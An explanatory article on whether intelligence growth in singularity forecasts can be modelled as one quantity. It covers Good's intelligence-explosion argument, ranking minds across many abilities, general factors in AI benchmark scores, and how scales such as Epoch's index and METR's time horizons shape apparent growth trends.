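# Single-dimension and multidimensional models of intelligence growth in singularity forecasts

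## The intelligence explosion and two meanings of "dimension"

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up as a result. Many people who forecast a technological singularity, a period of technological change too fast to foresee or steer, expect an intelligence explosion to cause it. Their forecasts often use a single-dimension model, in which one number, called intelligence or capability, determines its own growth, and the forecaster extends its curve into the future. Critics prefer multidimensional models, which contain several quantities that no single number can replace. Some critics use "dimension" to mean one of the separate skills that make up intelligence, while others use it to mean something besides intelligence that progress depends on, such as tools or institutions.

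### The argument from machine design

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", then argues in three steps.

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
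2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step doesn't follow directly from the second. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument depends on an unstated assumption of repetition, in which each system creates a successor that is better at AI research. The first round is fairly easy to believe. If people managed to build the machine, and it is better at design than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the tenth round will bring as large a gain as the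 first, or take as little time.

An earlier version, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), had a lower requirement. The machine only had to be "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one, so it could still be very bad at most other intellectual tasks.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, partly because of a guess about cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. This reply already treats intelligence as a single dimension that increases with spending.

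The loop now exists in part. Ord notes that AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The leading AI companies also talk increasingly about having one system design and build its successor. Whether such a loop speeds up largely on its own is now a practical question.

### From explosion to singularity

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to him to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Von Neumann had apparently meant ordinary progress, but Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than human to be essential. He expected these minds to speed up progress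 and create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. At that point, he thought, existing models of the future would stop working.

Besides AI, Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come about if large computer networks "wake up", people become closely joined to their computers, or biologists improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The same paper says it might never arrive if computer hardware stopped improving because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

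In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil broadened this idea by treating the history of life and then of technology as one accelerating process. He described the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil also thought that people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and he expected humans to merge with their machines. One can accept either Good's argument or Kurzweil's curve while doubting the other.

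### Four shapes of growth

Forecasters have used "explosion" for several kinds of curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level reached. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling.

In the table below, each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 10.

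| Shape | Start | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 148.41 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no value | no value |
| S-shaped | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 5.06 | 9.66 |

The formulas, with *t* in years, are 1 + 0.1*t* for the linear row, e^(0.1*t*) for the exponential, 10/(10 − *t*) for the hyperbolic and 10/(1 + 9e^(−*t*/9)) for the S-shaped.

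After two years, these curves would be hard to tell apart with a rough measuring instrument. Kurzweil complained that forecasters extend a straight line because a short stretch of an exponential looks straight. People who extend exponentials face the same difficulty. The exponential and the S-shaped curve are still close together at year 9, but by year 50 the exponential is fifteen times as high.

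The hyperbolic row ends early because its formula has no value at year 10. The first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. This is called a finite-time singularity, meaning that the solution of an equation goes to infinity at a definite date. Such a property of an equation neither implies nor follows from a technological singularity, which is a supposed period of history.

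Kurzweil forecasts a technological singularity in which growth rates "remain finite", so it is not a mathematical singularity. It is a rupture only from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date, as in Ord's example of a quantity whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

In the opposite case, an equation goes to infinity but history does not. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The equation put the human population at infinity in late 2026, and they named Friday, 13 November as doomsday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that they chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the serious estimate had a margin of five and a half years either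 way. The equation gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. But it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, and the population was just past 8 billion when the date arrived.

People who use such equations for AI mostly know this, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite. They expect the model to fail before the predicted date, but hope it describes much of the growth first. Some measures can also become infinite without a dramatic change in the system. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, but its accuracy on that task has only reached 100%.

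### Two definitions of intelligence

Plotting a growth curve also requires a quantity to measure, and "intelligence" has two common definitions. In everyday speech and in intelligence testing, the word refers to an individual's cognitive abilities, such as how well someone reasons, learns or remembers. Many writers on AI use a broader definition, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Individual cognitive abilities clearly contribute to this broader ability, but people disagree about how much of it they make up.

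The best rocket engineer alive could not send a rocket to the Moon from an uninhabited island, which has no fuel plant, machine tools, computers, or colleagues who know the many things the engineer never learned. An engineer moved there would be as intelligent as before by the first definition, but would lose most of that intelligence by the second. A space agency can reach the Moon even though no member of its staff could do so alone, and it could probably still get there with slightly less capable engineers.

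Good's argument shifts from one definition to the other. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares it with "any man", one person at a time. But no one person would build the first such machine. Good expected it to be extremely expensive, and its builders would presumably need laboratories, factories and a large stock of earlier designs. A machine that can outthink each engineer in an industry cannot necessarily outbuild the whole industry. The first round of the loop seemed sound above only because the argument treated "people" as a single designer for the machine to beat.

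A decent reply is that any machine surpassing everybody at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing tools and planning organizations, so it could in time supply whatever it lacked. Good also assumed that the machine would have a large computer and an information-retrieval system, and that it could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". The dispute is then about how long it would take to acquire what it lacks, and how much of that time better thinking could save.

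### Ability dimensions and growth factors

Critics of single-dimension models make two different objections, and often run them together.

In one sense, dimensions are ability dimensions, the separate skills that make up intelligence, such as mathematics, vision or planning. If one system scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in vision, and another scores 5 and 8, the second is ahead 13 to 12 with equal weights. If mathematics counts double, the first is ahead 21 to 18. Ord observes that researchers have not agreed on how to weight different capabilities to rank all systems. If no weighting is better than the rest, there will often be no answer to which system is more intelligent, and a curve of "intelligence" will have no definite height.

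Vinge, though he believed in the singularity, distinguished minds that merely run faster than ours from minds that are better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, then speed and quality are different dimensions, and we cannot infer from a forecast of faster minds that those minds will be able to do more.

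The other objection is about growth factors, the things besides intelligence that progress depends on: knowledge, tools, computing power and institutions. A critic can accept that intelligence is one number, and even that we know how to measure it, but still argue that this number does not determine its own growth. A cleverer designer still has to wait for the experiment to finish and the factory to open. Ord roughly estimates that redesigning the software around an AI model can take seconds, designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technique takes decades.

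In a single-dimension model, the growth of intelligence, *A*, depends on *A* alone. The objection about abilities replaces *A* with a list of numbers, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, one for each skill. The objection about growth factors can keep *A* as a single number, but makes its growth also depend on the state of knowledge, tools, computing power and institutions.

Either objection can be right while the other is wrong. If intelligence forms a perfect scale, but every advance in AI requires a new chip factory that takes four years to build however clever the designers are, then growth factors limit the explosion and ability dimensions are irrelevant. If intelligence forms no scale, but AI systems are excellent at the few skills AI research uses and need nothing else to improve those skills further, then they could still improve explosively at research, even though nobody could say how intelligent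 they were overall. This is much as in Good's 1959 version, where the machine only had to be good enough at design.

On its own, then, the point that intelligence consists of many abilities weakens the forecaster's graph more than the case for an explosion. An objection based on growth factors challenges the mechanism of the explosion, but listing other factors that matter is not enough. If intelligent machines produce knowledge and tools as fast as they need them, a modeler can write each of those factors as a function of *A*, which reduces the model to one variable again. To rule this out, the critic has to identify a bottleneck, an input so hard to replace that it limits overall growth however much the other inputs increase.

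## Can minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

To plot intelligence against time, a forecaster needs one number for each system that ranks it against the others. For any two minds, either one ranks above the other or they tie. The ranking must also be consistent, so that if mind A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Mathematicians call this a complete ordering. Height orders people this way, but intelligence orders minds this way only if there is a non-arbitrary way to combine many abilities into a total.

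### How weights decide the order

Suppose system A scores 90 on one ability and 40 on another, system B scores 60 on both, and system C scores 95 and 70. The table gives their weighted totals.

| Weight on first ability | Weight on second ability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 82.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 55 | 60 | 77.5 |

A ranks above B if the first ability has a weight above 0.4, and below B if the weight is lower. The scores don't determine which weights are right. C dominates A and B, meaning that it is better than either at both abilities, so it ranks first under any weights.

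Dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked, and it becomes rarer as more abilities are compared. If ten abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would lead on all ten 1 time in 512.

Comparing two systems by counting the abilities on which each wins avoids having to weight the abilities, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose system P scores 3, 2 and 1 on three abilities, Q scores 2, 1 and 3, and R scores 1, 3 and 2. Then P beats Q on two of the three abilities, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two.

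A specific purpose can determine how much weight to give each ability. A hospital choosing software to read scans can ignore how well it plays chess. Someone forecasting an intelligence explosion could weight each ability by how much it contributes to AI research. That scale would be defensible, but it would measure usefulness for AI research, and we could not infer from a high score how well a system does anything else.

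### Objections to a ladder of minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against ranking intelligence on a single dimension in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He compared the usual scale of intelligence to the old ladder of being, which put animals on the lower rungs and humans above them. Evolution has no such ladder. Every living species has billions of years of successful reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. Kelly thought minds can't be ranked this way either. If they could, he argued, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, but nobody has the evidence to do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is worse than us at many other kinds of thinking.

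He concluded from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That goes too far, because a machine that beat every person at every mental task would be smarter than people however the tasks were weighted. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in this way.

Kelly's better argument against such a machine is about trade-offs. Engineers can't optimize everything at once, and a general-purpose tool usually does each job worse than a specialized one. Machines have long outdone humans at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a fair reason to doubt that dominance will come easily, but it isn't a proof, because trade-offs apply most strictly when resources are fixed. A bigger system can be better than a smaller one at both of two tasks, and one AI system can contain many specialized parts.

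In the essay, Kelly also questions whether AI's ability grows exponentially. In 2017 he found no evidence that it was doubling at regular intervals, only that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially. Kurzweil told him that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels increase linearly. Kelly pointed out that linear growth is almost the opposite of an explosion.

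In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) adopt the broader definition of intelligence, based on achieving goals. They argue that there are many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to sort them into types or weigh those types. Human abilities look general to us partly because we live in environments where they work. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, and a dolphin could fault us for being unable to communicate by echolocation.

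They consider a more sophisticated formula than a weighted average. A researcher could list the types of task, weight them, measure a system on each, and add a rule that lowers the total if the system is hopeless at something important. This might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but another formula that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

This is convincing when the profiles of two minds differ a lot, as with a squirrel and a chess program, but plausible formulas don't necessarily disagree about every pair. It would be hard to find one that puts a language model from 2019 above the leading models of 2026. If each system in a series dominates the one before, the series can be fully ranked even if minds in general can't, although the ranking doesn't determine how far apart to plot the systems. So a forecaster may be able to keep a rough ranking of successive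 AI models while giving up on a scale that also includes people and squirrels.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that if intelligence has no linear order, it can't be the y axis of a graph of growth over time, so "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". They are right that the axis would need another label. Something narrower, such as the speed of AI research, could still grow exponentially, and the philosopher David Chalmers has stated the argument for an intelligence explosion without assuming a general scale of intelligence.

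### The betterness explosion

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether there is any single thing that an intelligence explosion could increase. In *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines someone who discovers the basics of a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve their own health, wealth and work habits, and then the theory itself. After several rounds they can build a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and soon they rule the world.

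A story about a "betterness" explosion sounds silly because "betterness" mostly describes what we want, and we have little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Hanson thinks "intelligence" in stories about an intelligence explosion means roughly mental betterness. Making a system broadly smarter means improving a wide range of its many useful capabilities, which is rarely quick. He allows an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug that left someone unable to think wears off and many of their abilities improve at once. He doesn't call an intelligence explosion impossible, but he wants clearer signs that a general theory of intelligence exists before he takes the fear of an explosion seriously.

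One reply is that intelligence, unlike betterness, may have a common mechanism. No single process improves both a haircut and an army, but a lot of thinking consists of finding patterns in past experience and using them to predict new cases. A better method of doing this could help with medicine, engineering and chess.

Language models provide some evidence for this reply. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that this one method took over a range of language tasks that specialized programs had dominated. Hanson's claim that very general methods are rare may still be true, but people seem to have found one. His doubts about speed are less affected, because the method needed enormous amounts of text and computing power,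 and the improvements took years, while the explosion he was criticizing would take days or weeks.

### The evidence that abilities go together

A model's scores in mathematics and programming are closely related, and this is the best defense of a single scale. If making a system smarter meant improving many unrelated capabilities, we could predict little about one score from the other. When abilities are correlated, most reasonable weightings give similar rankings, so the choice of weights matters less.

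The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for it. Researchers now apply his methods to AI models, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in place of mental tests. The simplest version, which *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out as one of several rival models, is

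score = loading × general factor + remainder.

Each test's loading reflects how strongly its score depends on the general factor, and the remainder covers luck and abilities specific to that test. Factor analysis, or the closely related principal component analysis, finds the loadings that let one number per model reproduce as much of the variation in the scores as possible. With five tests, one number would capture 100% of the variation if the scores always rose and fell together, and about 20% if they were unrelated.

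Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had results on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer compares this with an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which covered far more models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a general factor in creative work across six domains. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for each model's performance on a test of analogies, so it wasn't just reasoning ability.

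| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Variation on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | People | Various | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Not every study agrees. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models in which Burnell and colleagues found several factors, although the average correlation between tests was still 0.56. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions. One precondition is a set of tests broad enough to cover the important aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble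 such a set for people.

Epoch AI turned the general factor into a regularly updated scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 2 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 88%. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic,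 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Nobody chooses the index's weights by hand, which partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two roughly doubles its weight without changing any questions. They also say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains separate indices for different subjects, which show how much a model's score depends on the subject being tested. A model might have a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160. Anthropic's Claude models tend to score above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), although the gap in mathematics was within one point for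 two recent models. Differences of this size could change the order of models with similar scores but hardly affect comparisons between models released years apart.

### Why the scores are correlated

The high percentages overstate how closely models' abilities are linked, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among pupils aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend in scores over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained, at least in that small sample. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 when the benchmarks came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release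 dates.

Krakauer also looked at what remained after subtracting the general factor. The leftover scores mostly correlated negatively, averaging −0.24, which he interprets as specialization hidden by the factor. But when five tests contribute about equally to the factor, as these did, subtracting it produces an average correlation of about −0.25 anyway. The way the tests grouped is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic grouped with programming.

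A general factor is a summary of scores and need not correspond to any one thing inside the models. Psychologists have argued over this since Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability. If each test draws on many small skills, and the tests share some of those skills, the scores will be correlated. A common factor can also arise among language models because they learn from much of the same text and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

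### Uneven ability in the best models

A factor that ranks AI models against each other doesn't necessarily rank them against people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) confirmed a general factor across 156 models, then compared ten models with 11 people on a test that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. The people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had the full record available, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version.

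By November 2026 AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but models of the same generation could still give a wrong answer when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made by Google researchers, contains 544 such questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Every question fooled at least one model during development, and at least three out of four people solved each original without tools, usually in about a minute.

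The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, meaning all four of its questions on four tries each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. A model with an independent 2% chance of error on each try would get all sixteen right only 72% of the time. The top models did better because their errors were concentrated. They often missed one question repeatedly and answered its close variants correctly every time.

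Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. People were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and procedures, while the models showed the reverse order. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. If people and models differed only in their position on one scale, both should generally do worst on the same kinds of question.

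These results are better evidence of where the models are strong and weak than of how capable they are overall. The researchers selected questions that models get wrong, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. Individual people got only 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models got on a single try, and people didn't take the repeated test. The exam therefore doesn't establish that people are more reliable than the best models, even on easy questions.

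Other tests also show that people do better on some questions and models on others. In *HumanVQA* (2026), all eleven strong models correctly answered 18 questions about images that at most half the people got right. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people got right, only 261 were answered correctly by all eleven models. Only two of the 518 were missed by nine or more models, so the models also differed from one another in which questions they got wrong.

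Even among AI models, the best one overall may not be the best at everything. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception. As with systems A and B, anyone who gave color enough weight would rank Qwen-3.8-Max above GPT-6 Astra.

### Would the correlation survive further growth?

A forecaster who extends a single curve assumes that abilities will keep rising together. Whether they do depends on why they have risen together so far, and Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can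 do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

There is some evidence for the contingent world. When Epoch AI analyzed its own benchmark data, the general component explained only about half the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks. It had not made a similar effort in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional there. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and thinks that heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

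Krakauer reports that the general component peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 64% after developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which is too few to conclude that the general factor is breaking up. When he instead added models to the analysis one by one in order of release, the component stayed above 90% on the same four benchmarks.

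*Humanity's First Exam* provides more direct evidence that one kind of improvement can help some abilities much more than others. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning. When they reduced reasoning from high to low, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the sixteen-tries measure fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and procedures, but by only 3.1 points in vision.

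An intelligence explosion would test the correlation more severely, because AI systems would be improving whatever made them better at AI research. In the deep world, their other abilities would rise too, and a single curve could remain a good approximation. In the contingent world, research ability could improve rapidly while vision or practical judgment improved only as fast as someone funded work on it. Forecasting what the resulting systems could do would then require a separate curve for each ability.

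## Can a trend in intelligence be extended on its own?

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, a forecaster couldn't say that intelligence was growing exponentially, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are. Ord thinks this problem is much less widely recognized than the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence.

### How the scale determines the shape

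If a company releases a better system every year for five years, different sets of scores can rank the systems in the same order but show different trends. Progress is linear if the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and exponential if they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If they are 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and 96.875, progress looks nearly finished.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) uses temperature to explain what a ranking lacks. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so one temperature can be double another. Percentage growth, and therefore exponential growth, also needs a scale with a true zero.

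The Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaningful zero point, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than a model with 130. Lewis notes that Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale. The spacing between models also depends on the formula that converts test scores into capability. With the formula's slope set to 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other formulas can fit the scores equally well but space the models differently, although Lewis expects the broad picture to stay much the same.

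Chess has a better scale than most activities. Under the Elo rating system, the odds that one player beats another are 10^(*d*/400), where *d* is the first player's rating minus the second's. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.78 to 1. If a chess program gained 100 points a year and kept playing an opponent who never improved, its results, ignoring draws, would be as follows.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
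|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.62 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

The rating lead grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning flattens out near 100%. Ord criticizes papers that describe progress in chess as merely linear. They could equally have called it exponential, and it is unclear which description is better.

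Everyone agrees on what it means to win a chess game, but most work has no opponent, so odds of winning don't easily carry over to it. As Lewis points out, a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their ability in a familiar unit, time. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) calculated it in four steps in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

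1. They assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the file that contains a list of computer commands. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.
2. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours altogether. For each task they averaged the times of the successful attempts. They estimated the length of 21 tasks without such timings.
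3. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures.
4. They plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line.

The curve in step 3 has the formula

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the time people take to complete the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

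OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, or grew by a factor of 3.4 a year. Growth has since become much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

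A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long a model works alone. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The figure also applies only to the kind of task METR tested. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly.

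Estimates for individual models are rough. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates also depend on which people are timed on the tasks. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

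The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because it stays the same if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 rose only from 195.8 to 196.5 days. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the doubling time. METR may have misjudged how long the longest tasks take, since people rarely attempted them.

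### The same progress on another scale

Hours have a true zero, so "the horizon doubled" has a definite meaning, but it doesn't imply that the model became twice as capable or that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For the AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

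We can also describe the same progress by how often a system succeeds on tasks of a fixed length. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a one-hour task is then 2^(−1/*h*), where *h* is its horizon in hours.

| Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success on one-hour tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% | 50% |
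| 2 hours | 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 96% | 4% |

If each row is one year, the horizon grows exponentially and the number of doublings grows linearly. The success rate rises by 21 percentage points in the first year but only 4 in the last, so progress on that scale is slowing.

Real systems don't fail at a constant rate. If they did, the length of task they complete 80% of the time would be about a third of their 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was a quarter to a sixth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore depend more on the particular task than on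 bad luck along the way. This changes the percentages in the table, but success rates must still flatten out as they approach 100%.

Which scale to use depends on what the system is for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs. The autopilot is useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, so the last percentage point of reliability matters most. The research system could change the world even if it failed most of the time.

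Lewis also argues against treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability. METR estimated a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. This sounds absurd, but any quantity that more than doubles increases by more than its entire previous value. The example therefore shows only that our ordinary sense of "more capable" doesn't follow the horizon, which could still be a meaningful measure. Lewis suspects the exponential trend partly reflects how people work, since the time we need may rise exponentially as a task gets harder for us.

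*How to game the METR plot* makes the stronger claim that once METR assumes the curve in step 3, a straight line on the logarithmic graph follows almost automatically, because each new model solves a few more tasks. This is partly right. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so steady gains in the total score tend to appear as repeated doublings of the horizon. But the formula doesn't make the gains steady, and the line would have gone flat if new models had stopped solving longer tasks in 2024.

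### What survives a change of scale

The choice of scale matters even more when a forecaster expects a measure to go to infinity. Physicists distinguish a coordinate singularity, which comes from the way they measure something, from an essential singularity, which no change of measurement removes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had infinities at its edge and its center, and physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the edge was an artifact of his coordinates. Ord applies this distinction to AI. A system that never makes a mistake has an infinite time between mistakes, which Ord treats as a coordinate singularity.

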